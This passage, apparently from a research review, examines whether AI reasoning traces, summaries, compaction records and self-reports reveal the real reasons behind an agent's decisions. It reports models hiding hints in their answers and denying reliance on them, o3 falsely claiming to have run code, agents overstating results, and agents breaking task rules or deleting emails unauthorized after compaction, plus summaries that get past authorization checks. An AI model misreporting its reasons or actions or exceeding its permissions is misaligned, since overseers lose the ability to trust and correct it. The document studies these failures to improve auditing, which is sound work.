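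The share of cases in which the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the answer did not ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but none of the 819 answers did. Answer format probably explains much of this. Young read more than 60 cases and found that the models with the highest rates usually answered with a single letter. In one case, Step-3.5-Flash correctly reasoned in its chain of thought that the right main bronchus is wider and more vertical than the left, which made A the right option. The chain of thought then mentioned that the answer key gave C, and the model answered only "C".

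An answer that is only a letter gives no reasons, so it can't mislead anyone about why the model chose it. The insurer's final report runs to several paragraphs, so we can infer little from the 55.4% figure about how often such a report would hide the real reason.

An answer with an explanation can mislead more than a bare answer. For one question about diabetic patients and urinary catheters, the prompt included an answer supposedly taken from the answer key without authorization. Step-3.5-Flash attributed its choice to "the given information" without saying how that information had been obtained. DeepSeek-R1 argued that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer mineral deposits on a catheter. It had not made this argument in its chain of thought, where it had found a reason to prefer a different option. R1 had one of the lowest rates in the study (23.7%), so a low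 rate does not rule out invented reasons. Young does not report how often models invented reasons.

GPT-OSS-120B once wrote in its chain of thought that it would not call an option false in its answer, "to avoid confusion". Young takes this as direct evidence that the model was planning to conceal something, but this is only one example, and it concerns a doubt about the answer, not the hint.

Searching for keywords also makes the comparison less certain. The list includes common words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a model may use without referring to the hint. A 4,000-token chain of thought is much more likely to contain an accidental match than a one-letter answer, so the method may exaggerate the gap. Missed paraphrases could change the gap in either direction. In about 6.5% of cases the model reached its length limit, which may have cut off part of the answer, though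 Young estimates that this added at most three percentage points to the gap.

What models disclosed also depended on the kind of hint. When models followed a professor's opinion, 58.8% mentioned the professor in both texts and only 2.4% in neither. When they followed an answer they had supposedly given earlier, 72.2% mentioned it only in the chain of thought. The figures for the professor are mildly encouraging about influences like the broker's email, but the professor's opinion was in the user's message, not in a tool result.

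### What a displayed summary can omit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give customers a summary in place of the raw chain of thought. Google describes its version, on the developer page *Gemini thinking*, as a summary of the model's "raw thoughts". Developers have to request the summaries from Google and OpenAI.

Some other companies show the model's raw reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists the practices of seven providers in March 2026. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral returned the raw text both in their apps and to developers' programs. xAI showed a summary in its app and gave developers' programs no readable reasoning. The paper also lists Anthropic as returning raw reasoning to developers for Claude Opus 4, which conflicts with Anthropic's documentation.

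Summaries can make a chain of thought easier to read as well as keep the original private. In a survey for the same paper, several of nine experienced users complained that a raw chain of thought was too long or lacked a summary. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions two reasons for providers to keep the original private: competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Anthropic likewise says that summarizing prevents misuse. A summary that left out the broker's email would still serve both purposes, because neither requires it to disclose what influenced the answer.

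Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but which ideas are key depends on what the reader wants to know. A summarizer could reasonably treat a remark about the family's twenty years with the company as minor, even though an auditor looking for favouritism would want that remark more than anything else.

Some summaries use the first person, as if the model had written them. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks for the capital of France. The "I" in the summary considers adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer says only that the capital is Paris. Without the raw text, a reader can't tell whether the idea of mentioning the city's charm came from the model or the summarizer.

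Developers can at least find out how much text the summarizer condensed. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens for each response, and Anthropic charges for the full reasoning even if it shows only a summary or nothing. If the insurer received a 200-token summary of 6,000 tokens of reasoning, its staff would know the summary was a thirtieth of the original length, but not what it left out.

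A missing summary doesn't mean that the model did no reasoning. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, someone replying on OpenAI's behalf confirmed that the older model o3 sometimes returned no summary, particularly when the developer had given it tools. That would make agents harder to audit, because they need tools.

Very little published research compares providers' summaries with the original reasoning. The closest evidence comes from *OwlSight* (2026), which tests a program that looks for deception and other problems in chains of thought. The researchers shortened the chains of thought themselves, removing redundant reasoning but keeping the answer and the key logical steps. The program retained most of its performance, with a moderate decline. This suggests that a good summary can preserve much of what a monitor needs. But nobody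 outside the providers can check whether their summarizers also keep the key steps. Even a summary that does could omit an improper influence, because the influence may not look like a logical step.

According to Davies and Bearman, a recent OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed excerpts from their chains of thought next to "plain-language interpretations", presumably because the originals were hard to read. Readers can compare the two, but only for examples that OpenAI selected. A proper comparison would need a large sample chosen by someone else. This is possible in principle, since developers shared raw chains of thought with METR for a pilot risk assessment. Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders such access, which would let them check the developers' published scores.

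Until someone makes this comparison, results based on summaries, such as the GPT-5.6 models' low scores on wrong hints, are hard to interpret.

### Asking the model afterwards

The claims manager could ask the model whether the broker's email affected its decision. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested this kind of question on 11 models. Mehta added wrong hints to exam questions, such as a tag marking an option as verified or a remark that a usually reliable user favoured it. Given an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 responses. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them, the models said in 99.4% of cases that they had noticed.

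Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and deliberately left them out. The experiment can't establish this, because the hint was still in the conversation when a model was asked about hints, and the model could have first noticed it then. Mehta acknowledges that asking about hints may itself have prompted models to report them.

The 20.7% also isn't a cue-test score, because it includes responses in which the model ignored the hint. In one example, a tag marked a wrong answer to "What does GDP stand for?" as verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the right answer and explained it without mentioning the tag. The tag had apparently made no difference, so the explanation left out nothing important.

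The informative cases are the 382 responses in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it. Mehta classifies 65 of them as later admissions and 317 as denials. The models could leave the hint unmentioned in two conditions, the ordinary one and another in which they were told that researchers were monitoring their reasoning. Across both, only about 33 of 3,819 replies failed to confirm that the model had noticed a hint. Unless the counts are wrong, most of the 317 denials are therefore presumably about whether the hint influenced the answer, and need not contradict the 99.4%.

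On that reading, the study's result would be close to that of *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), even though that paper's title suggests the opposite. The paper extends the hint experiments of Yanda Chen and colleagues by directly asking models to reflect on unusual content in the prompt. The models flatly denied relying on the hints, even when they had permission to use them and their answers showed that they had. The main difference is that Mehta's headline figure counts models that admitted noticing a hint, whereas the other paper measures whether they admitted relying on it. A model can truthfully report that a file contains a broker's email and still be wrong about whether the email affected the payment.

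Even a model's admission that a hint influenced it may not come from any memory of the decision. In one of Mehta's examples, GPT-5.2 named Jupiter as the Red Planet after a hint suggested it, and cited the Great Red Spot as justification. When questioned, it replied that the hint may have influenced it more than it had realized. Anyone reading the conversation would have reached the same conclusion, because it contained an easy question, a wrong hint and a wrong answer that matched the hint.

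Mehta told models to look for hints before answering and to state what they found. In the main experiment, every response then counted as mentioning the hint. In a smaller experiment, however, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with the instruction, and the share of answers that followed the wrong hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. The questions were not matched between conditions, which may explain part of the change.

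When the instruction was the same but the questions contained no hints, 68.2% of 220 responses were still counted as reporting one. Some of these reports were real mistakes. When asked for the largest mammal, Claude Opus 4 suggested that including the blue whale among the options was a hint because the blue whale was so well known. But the program that counted the reports searched for words such as "hint" and "notice", so it could also have counted a correct statement that there were no hints. Mehta did not check its output by hand. The false-alarm rate may therefore be much lower than 68.2%, and the perfect score in the main experiment is equally uncertain.

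An auditor also has to know what information the model receives when it answers. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 don't receive their reasoning from earlier turns, so they would have to work out a reason for the payment from the documents and the final report. Newer models may also lack their earlier reasoning, because from GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI's system removes it if someone has rewritten an earlier part of the conversation. If an engineer changed the wording of the broker's email in a tool result and then asked the model about its decision, the model would answer without its original reasoning. OpenAI's responses can include the reason for such a removal, so the insurer should store that reason with the reply.

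### Access to internal states

Calling a false denial a lie assumes that the model knew what had influenced it. The Transformer architecture doesn't rule this out, because later tokens can draw on activations computed for earlier ones. But a model can also produce an explanation from what it learned about explanations in general, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have done when explaining how it added numbers.

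In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models have real access to their internal states. He recorded the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective setting, and it hardly ever reported a thought when none had been injected. This is better evidence of access than Mehta's follow-up question could provide, because the concept did not appear in the text, so the model couldn't find it by rereading.

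In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended more often when Lindsey also added the matching concept to the activations from before the reply. Its judgement about its own intention therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on how well the word fitted the text.

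These results show that some access is possible, but not that models can explain their decisions. The best models still failed in about four out of five trials. Detecting a strong, artificial signal may be much easier than working out which of several ordinary considerations decided an outcome. Lindsey stressed that the ability was unreliable and that models may make up the details they add to a correct report.

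Later work found the ability to be fragile. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reproduced the 20% success rate with Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, but performance collapsed when researchers made the task multiple-choice. The same model could judge the strength of the injected signal with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It seems to have detected the signal more reliably than it could identify what the signal was.

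Other evidence suggests that models have no special access to their own workings. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, comparing what each model said about a sentence with the probabilities it assigned to the words. A model's statements predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

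The two kinds of result are compatible, since a model could detect some internal signals and have no useful access to others. If the model's reply admits an influence, the insurer has a reason to look more closely at the email. A denial is much weaker evidence, because models often deny influences that experiments have shown.

### Reports on completed work

An agent's final report can be wrong about what the agent did or why. A reader can use the event log to catch a false claim about an action, such as "I checked the policy dates", but not a false claim about a reason, such as "I paid because the leak was short". A report may therefore describe every action accurately and still give the wrong reason for the payment.

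Language models' false reports of their own actions became well known in April 2025, when the research organization Transluce published tests of an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run Python programs although it had no tool for running code. In one conversation, it gave a number that it said it had found and confirmed to be prime with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error, which it had also invented.

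Transluce suggested several possible causes. One was that o3 did not receive its reasoning from earlier turns, so it was being asked about work it could no longer see. Another was that training had rewarded confident answers over admissions that it didn't know. Whatever the cause, a log of tool calls would have disproved o3's account, because it would have contained no Python program.

Agents that have the right tools can still misreport what they achieved. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that agents working on AI research overstated their results in their write-ups. These overstatements are harder to detect than a missing tool call, because the agent may have run the experiments. Someone has to compare the conclusions with the recorded results, and perhaps repeat the work. Similarly, if the insurer's agent opens the plumber's report and then writes that the plumber confirmed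 a short leak, the log shows only that the agent opened the report. A reader would have to check the report itself to find that the plumber never gave a date.

Developers publish some evidence on honesty in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's recent cards include scores for unfaithful thinking, which persists but is becoming less common in its more powerful models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra suggested that the model's chain of thought was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and the existing tests differ too much to compare companies fairly. These scores concern the chain of thought, so a customer who receives only the final report would need separate figures for how often an agent misstates its actions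 and how often it misstates its reasons.

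## What happens when a summary replaces the history?

A compaction summary is mainly for the model, unlike a final report, which people read. Once the agent's text has outgrown the context window, the model works from the summary, so any reason missing from the summary is also missing from the model's input. Like a final report, the summary can't have caused the decisions it describes, because the agent had already made them, but it can affect everything the agent does next. Even if the insurer's agent made the first payment for some other reason, the words "short leak, confirmed by plumber" in its summary could well be why it pays the second invoice.

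### From one summary to the next

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that most current agents follow. Before each model call, the agent's controller checks how much text has accumulated. If the text exceeds a threshold, for example 95% of the context window, the controller sends it to a model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary, then replaces the text with the summary. Some agents first try measures that take less computation. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code compresses large tool results, and OpenCode, an open-source alternative, can delete old tool results.

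Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, write the t-th compaction as

M_t = C(P, M_{t−1}, H_t, R_t)

- P is the fixed prompt, which contains the system's instructions and the task and never changes.
- M_{t−1} is the previous summary, which is empty the first time.
- H_t is the history since the previous compaction.
- R_t is the most recent interaction, which the controller keeps word for word.
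- C is the compressor, the model that writes the new summary M_t.

The agent continues from P, M_t and R_t. H_t is no longer in the model's input, so M_t is the model's only record of that work. At the next compaction, the compressor writes M_{t+1} from M_t and whatever has happened since.

At the insurer, H₁ runs from the opening of the claim form to the payment, and includes the plumber's report, the broker's email and the chain of thought. M₁ reduces all this to a few lines, including the false "confirmed by plumber". If the second invoice leads to another compaction, the compressor works from M₁ and the new steps in H₂. The plumber's report is in neither, unless the agent has reopened it, so the compressor has nothing to correct the mistake with.

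Tirmazi and colleagues note that agents often still store the full transcript, but that writing a fresh summary from it for every request would be slow and expensive. They calculate that summarizing a history of 800,000 tokens in 100,000 tokens would take Claude Fable 5 about 26 minutes and cost 13 dollars each time. Most agents therefore build each summary on the last one, and Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

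An auditor with the stored transcript can read H₁, but the agent may not have used it when it handled the second invoice. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) saved the full history to a file and told the agent where to find it, but this did no better than an ordinary summary. On PaperBench, a test of reproducing published research, it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24.

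*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stores every original message and makes a new selection for each user request, instead of writing a summary. The program favours messages that the model drew on heavily in earlier turns and messages that share names with the new request, then adds the messages those depend on. It always keeps the user's own messages. If the claims manager asked about the broker by name, the email could return to the model's input in its original wording. The method needs measurements from inside the network, which the insurer can't get.

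A model has to write a summary before it knows what questions the summary will be used to answer. Tirmazi and colleagues compare this to a problem in which one person reads the history and sends a single short message to a second person, who must use it to answer a question the first person didn't know in advance. They prove that, for any permitted error rate, the shortest possible summary is exactly as long as the shortest such message. They also gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that every later question would be whether a given item was among them. Answers based on the compacted text were close to random guesses, and a Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, did substantially better at the same size. A long list is unusually hard to summarize, but a question like "why did you pay the first invoice?" also comes after the model has chosen what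 to keep, usually without any warning that someone would ask it.

### What summaries add

Compaction prompts usually ask for more than a record of events. Min and Chen collected 29 of them from published agent software and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. Nine ask for decisions and the reasons for them, and another nine ask for decisions alone. So at each compaction, the compressor also reasons again about where the task stands and what should happen next.

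Min and Chen measured how much of this reasoning has a basis in the history by running OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent, with GPT-5.6 Luna. The agent attempted 90 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, three times each. They counted a summary entry as supported if an environment output or the previous summary established its content. A judge model called Jev, which returns a probability instead of text, labelled all 26,881 entries.

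| Section of the summary | Entries | Share without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

Entries without a source can still be correct. In a sample of entries about decisions and to-dos, 90.6% of those without a source were correct, compared with 92.2% of those with one. An entry counted as correct if following it would not break any of the benchmark's checks.

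The definition also affects these percentages. The user's original instruction does not count as a source, because it stays in the prompt P and the agent can always reread it. OpenClaw automatically copies that instruction into the pending requests, which probably explains much of the 86.1%. The previous summary does count as a source. The insurer's "confirmed by plumber" has no source when it first appears in M₁, but when it appears again in M₂, M₁ counts as its source. This probably explains part of the fall in the unsupported share, from 29.2% at the first compaction to 12.6% from the third onwards.

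The compressor kept writing new unsupported entries about decisions and to-dos. Each summary contained about four, although only 20.5% reappeared in the next one. Supported entries of this kind disappeared almost as quickly, with 22.6% remaining one summary later and 10.1% after three. Some of these disappearances are harmless, since a finished to-do should disappear and the count treats a thoroughly reworded entry as gone. But an auditor who has only the latest summary will probably find few of the decisions recorded in earlier ones.

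Min and Chen also traced each failed run back to the action that caused the failure. They excluded nine runs of a task with a faulty reference solution, which left 35. In 29 of these, the action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Environment outputs supported only four of those entries, contradicted three, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22.

In one of these runs, the user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The compressor turned this into the to-do "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message". The agent then sent every title in the user's note, including some the friend had not asked for. Someone who investigated the message using only the text after compaction would find the to-do and correctly conclude that the agent had acted on it, but could not tell from that text that the instruction to send the whole list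 came from the compressor and not from the user.

The figure of 29 out of 35 needs some caution. Nine of the 35 runs came from a single type of task, and when Min and Chen counted each kind of failure once per task type, 15 of 19 followed a summary entry. Language models did the tracing, although two independent rounds agreed on every run. An agent might also have taken the same action without the entry. In another example, a user asked for a copy of a habit log and mentioned that they had not meditated that day. The compressor recorded a decision to leave meditation out, but the log needed a "no" in that line. The agent deleted the line in two of three runs. The entry made this mistake more likely, but in the third run the agent had the same entry in its summary and did the task correctly.

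### Deleting entries that have no source

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, checks each summary before the agent uses it. A program splits the summary into entries and searches the environment outputs in H_t for relevant passages. Jev estimates the probability that an entry draws on one of these outputs or on the last summary. An entry that only states a plan, a decision or an interpretation of the task should score low. The program keeps an entry unchanged if the probability is at least 0.5. Otherwise it deletes the entry, so the next summary can't draw on it either. The entry about leaving out meditation scored 0.15, so the program deleted it. The agent then went back to the user's own words and succeeded in all three runs.

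The researchers tested the method on two benchmarks with two models each. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs rose in all four settings, by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The largest rise was from 64.3% to 73.2%, compared with 78.6% when the agent kept its full history. Average accuracy rose in three settings and fell by one point in the fourth.

The judge is usually right when it accepts an entry, but it also rejects many that have a source. In a check on 300 entries about decisions and to-dos, 96.9% of the entries it accepted had a source, but it accepted only 64.2% of the entries that had one. The shares in the table are therefore upper limits under the study's definition. Some deletions also did harm. On one task, the judge removed a note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients, and one of the two models then failed in two of three runs.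 In three of the four settings, results were worse when the compressor judged its own entries than when nothing was deleted.

Having a source doesn't make an entry true either. "Short leak, confirmed by plumber" would probably pass, because it contains information from a real report about a real leak. The method could also remove evidence about the agent's reasons. In the main experiments it kept 84% to 93% of the entries listed as decisions, but a line such as "did not ask for more evidence, to avoid delay" states only a decision and its motive. Deleting it might make the agent more reliable, but an auditor would lose the only line that explained the payment.

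### What summaries lose

Salle and colleagues used ProgramBench to measure what disappears when a summary replaces the history. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The task sets three rules: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and an original implementation. Min and Chen's set-up protects the task in a fixed prompt, but here the rules are in the first user message, which the summary replaces along with everything else. They survive only if the compressor restates them. The compaction prompt includes an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

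| Model | Rules missing from a summary, on average (of 3) | Summaries with all three missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Across the three models, the average summary was missing 0.92 rules at the first compaction, 1.93 at the tenth and 2.65 at the thirtieth. Losses build up because a compressor can't restate a rule that is no longer in its input. But part of the rise is probably because the GPT models, which dropped the most rules, compacted much more often than Claude and so make up most of the later averages.

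Real users' instructions survived more often. Salle and colleagues took 44 recorded sessions between programmers and agents and had a model extract 269 constraints that were in force just before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second, stricter judge. Summaries omitted requirements for what to build 6.2% of the time, but they omitted instructions about how to work 35.9% of the time and limits on what the agent could touch 36.8% of the time. Salle and colleagues suggest that a compressor keeps what the agent needs to continue, which may not include what it needs to continue correctly. If so, summaries may also drop the reasons for past decisions, since an agent can often continue without them.

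In one experiment, Salle and colleagues deleted all but the model's most recent chains of thought before it wrote its summary. GPT-5.4's score on PaperBench fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse. The evidence is limited, with only three research papers and two runs on each, but GPT-5.4's older reasoning seems to have contained something useful that its tool calls and their results did not. The compaction prompt also calls for the reasons behind important technical decisions. A model that can't read the original reasoning has to infer those reasons from the actions, which tends to produce plausible reasons but doesn't reliably produce faithful ones. Salle and colleagues did not examine the reasons given in the summaries, with or without the deletion.

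### Do agents break the rules they lose?

The timing of violations on ProgramBench suggests that missing rules may explain much of the GPT models' cheating, but little of Claude Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before the first compaction, when the rules were still in its input. The GPT models broke a rule in 21 runs. The first violation came before any compaction in only one of those runs, and in 15 it came after a summary that had dropped the rule in question.

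Even for the GPT models, this doesn't show that dropping a rule from the summary caused the violation. Their summaries dropped most rules at almost every compaction, so nearly any later violation would follow a summary without the rule. Salle and colleagues therefore compared dropped rules with kept ones, looking only at runs with no violation before the first compaction. Agents broke a dropped rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%), a difference that could easily be chance. In the real sessions, agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped rules that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 kept ones (19%), which could also be chance. Cheating could also cause the omission, if an agent that is already cheating is less likely to restate the rule in its summary.

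Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, provide better evidence that a lost rule can change behaviour. They asked an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, they sent a scripted message that told it to continue but didn't authorize any deletions. It then deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary.

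The researchers then repeated the second half with the same summaries and mailboxes, but restated the instruction in the first message after compaction. Deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13, so the missing instruction was at least partly responsible. The content of the summaries also seems to have mattered, since deletions still occurred in those 13 sessions. In one session, for example, the summary had redefined the task as deleting promotional mail and spam.

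In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into texts of about 100,000 tokens, and the compressors kept only 17% of them on average. The test was harsh because the constraint usually stood at the very beginning and many of the texts were separate conversations joined together. With texts of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90% in one scenario. But no compressor kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that occurred naturally in programming tasks. Stronger models, different material or different judges may explain why Salle and colleagues found a much higher figure, 81%, in real sessions.

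A user's constraints are relatively easy to preserve when a summary replaces the history. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived, copy any constraint into a separate list, and attach the list to every later summary. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints. A similar list of reasons would be much harder to compile, because an agent's reason for a decision, unlike a user's constraint, may never appear in the text.

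### Whose words are they?

A summary can also keep a statement but omit who made it. If M₁ includes the words "quick settlement requested", the request could have come from the customer, a manager at the insurer or the broker. An auditor would judge the payment differently in each case.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines how compaction affects security software that infers an agent's permissions from the user's request. Claude Code, and Codex when it compacts on the user's own machine, insert the summary as if it were a message from the user. They did so in all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded. The security software can then treat the summary as the user's request, including anything in it that came from emails or web pages, and may permit actions that it had blocked before the compaction.

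Labeling a summary helps only in part. Min and Chen mention an agent called Hermes, which puts a notice before each summary telling the model to treat it as background, not as instructions. But Fei and colleagues prove that software that sees only text can tell a forged record from a genuine one only as far as their wording differs. They propose authenticating the user's messages on arrival and passing them word for word to the security software, while the agent continues to work from the summary. An auditor could also use these stored messages to check which instructions really came from the user, though not how the agent weighed them.

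### Good scores without reasons

Agents often do their tasks just as well after compaction, so one could argue that none of this matters much. Salle and colleagues forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and about twice at the highest, but its scores hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was similarly stable. GPT-5.3-Codex was less robust, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

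Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores largely to the benchmarks. The goal never changes, and no user adds instructions. The agent's work also stays on disk, so it can recover most of what the summary omits by rereading its files. Those files contain the results of its decisions but not necessarily the reasons. Similarly, the insurer's agent could handle the second invoice correctly using the policy and the amount already paid, without any record of why it accepted the first claim.

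A stable or rising average can also hide changes in individual answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, had a small model work on olympiad mathematics and summarize its progress at fixed intervals. Accuracy rose from 38.9% without summaries to 41.4% with them. But answers switched between right and wrong 2,495 times after a summary, and 1,009 of those switches (40.4%) were from right to wrong. Some answers might have changed anyway as the model kept working, but once an answer has changed, the reasoning behind the earlier one no longer explains the result. Timing also affected accuracy, which reached 45.5% without additional training when the model used a checklist to avoid summarizing in the middle of a derivation.

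Developers can also train a model to write summaries that preserve its later behaviour. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, did this with a model of 4 billion parameters. In addition to rewarding it for completing tasks, they penalized differences between what it did with the summary and what it would have done with the full history:

D = Σ D_KL[ π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | full history) ]

Here π is the model's probability distribution over the next token, and the sum covers every token of its actions until the next compaction or the end of the task. D is zero if replacing the history with the summary doesn't change these probabilities. On a set of difficult search questions, the trained model got 62.8% right, compared with 58.2% for a model that had learned from task success alone. A model with four times the context window and no compaction got 63.8%. On programming tasks, the corresponding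 figures were 51.1%, 46.8% and 55.5%.

This training rewards summaries for their effects, and a summary can have the right effects without giving any reasons. If the broker's email had made the insurer's agent more generous, the line "settle this family's invoices promptly" might fully preserve that generosity without mentioning the email. Better results also did not require fuller summaries. When Jiang and colleagues applied the penalty only to the model's actions after compaction, not to the summaries, accuracy on the search questions rose from 58.2% to 60.3%, while the average summary shrank by more than half.

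None of these studies measures whether a summary gives the real reasons for past decisions. Min and Chen come closest, because their entries include decisions, but they checked only where the content came from and whether it was correct. The OpenClaw prompt they used also calls for decisions but not the reasons behind them. Salle and colleagues used a prompt that does call for reasons, but they scored only the rules. Wang and colleagues measured whether constraints survive and whether agents obey them, and Fei and colleagues measured what the security software permits. The other experiments scored recall of facts, answers or task success.

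Researchers could fill this gap with a cue test. They would plant a cue like the broker's email and select the runs in which it changed the decision and the chain of thought included it as a reason. They would then compact the history of each run and count how many summaries still included that reason. Repeating the count after a second and third compaction would show how quickly such reasons disappear and whether the compressor replaces them with better-sounding ones.

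## Does handing steps to a program or solver make the written reasons the real ones?

A model can act for reasons other than those in its chain of thought or its summaries. One way around this is to have a symbolic component, a part of the system that follows explicit rules, compute the answer instead of the model. The model writes down the facts and rules, and the symbolic component works out the answer from that text alone.

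### Faithfulness by construction

The insurer's rule program already works this way. It receives only the fact list, so the broker's email can affect its result only through that list.

The fact list is an ideal record by the three conditions of Jia, Benton and Easley. If C is the list and A is the program's result, H(A | C) and I(P; A | C) are both zero, because the same list always gives the same result. Changing the list can also change the result. No chain of thought guarantees this, and the insurer can establish it for the fact list without an experiment.

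Several systems from 2022 and 2023 extended the idea to problems for which nobody had written the rules in advance. In *PAL* (2022), short for program-aided language models, the model writes its reasoning as a program. For the kitchen claim, it might write:

damage = 8400
excess = 500
payment = damage − excess

A Python interpreter then does the subtraction. On 13 reasoning tasks, this gave more accurate results than much larger models. Lyu and colleagues proposed a similar method, Faithful CoT, in 2023. In that method, according to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), a solver processes the model's translation of the question and can show its steps. *Logic-LM* (2023) applies the idea to logic problems, and *LLM+P* (2023) applies it to planning, using PDDL, a formal language for listing the objects, starting facts and goal of a planning task.

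| System | The model receives | The model writes | The symbolic component returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PAL* | A word problem | A program | The program's output, which is the answer |
| Faithful CoT | A question | A translation into a formal language | The answer and the steps leading to it |
| *Logic-LM* | A logic problem and a question about it | Both in symbolic form | A symbolic answer, which a model or a fixed rule turns back into words |
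| *LLM+P* | A description of a planning task | A PDDL file | A sequence of actions |

### Limiting what each step can see

Many tasks are hard to put into a formal language. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, kept ordinary language but split each reasoning step between two model calls, one that selects facts and one that draws a conclusion from them. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, then trained separate models for these jobs and restricted what each could see:

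1. The selection model reads the question and a numbered list of statements. It outputs only the numbers of the statements to use, so it can't invent any.
2. The inference model receives those statements but not the question, and writes one statement that follows from them. The system adds this to the list.
3. A halting model decides whether the newest statement is enough to answer the question. If so, it receives that statement and the answer options, and picks the closest option. If not, another round begins.

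The inference model doesn't receive the question, so the question can't bias its inferences towards a convenient answer. On school science questions with distracting statements mixed in, this system made up facts in 0% of problems, compared with 60% for a model of the same size that wrote the whole proof and answer in one go. Creswell and Shanahan also replaced the statements with ones from an unrelated problem. The model that wrote everything in one go still got 30% of the answers right, compared with 9% for the restricted system, so some of its apparent reasoning from the statements was probably recall or guesswork.

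The restrictions don't ensure that each inference is correct, as Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge. They also don't explain why the system selected some facts and not others. If the insurer's system never selected the plumber's remark about staining, the claim would look stronger than it was even if every step in the record were valid.

Question decomposition limits what the model sees in a similar way. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model break a question into subquestions and answer them separately. They found that this made the stated reasoning more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought, at some loss of accuracy. At the insurer, a model call that receives only the plumber's report and the question "When did the leak begin?" can't be influenced by the broker's email. But the model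 that writes the subquestions has read the whole file. It could ask "Does the report show that the leak lasted more than 14 days?" or "Does the report show that it lasted less?" The correct answer to both is no, and which one the model asks may well decide the claim.

### Errors in translation

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, divide the work of a model and a solver into formalising the question (translating it from ordinary language into the solver's input), deciding it, and narrating the result to the user. The solver can supply a certificate that another program can check, but the certificate covers only the decision. Similarly, the reasoning in *Logic-LM* is guaranteed to be faithful only if the model has formulated the problem correctly.

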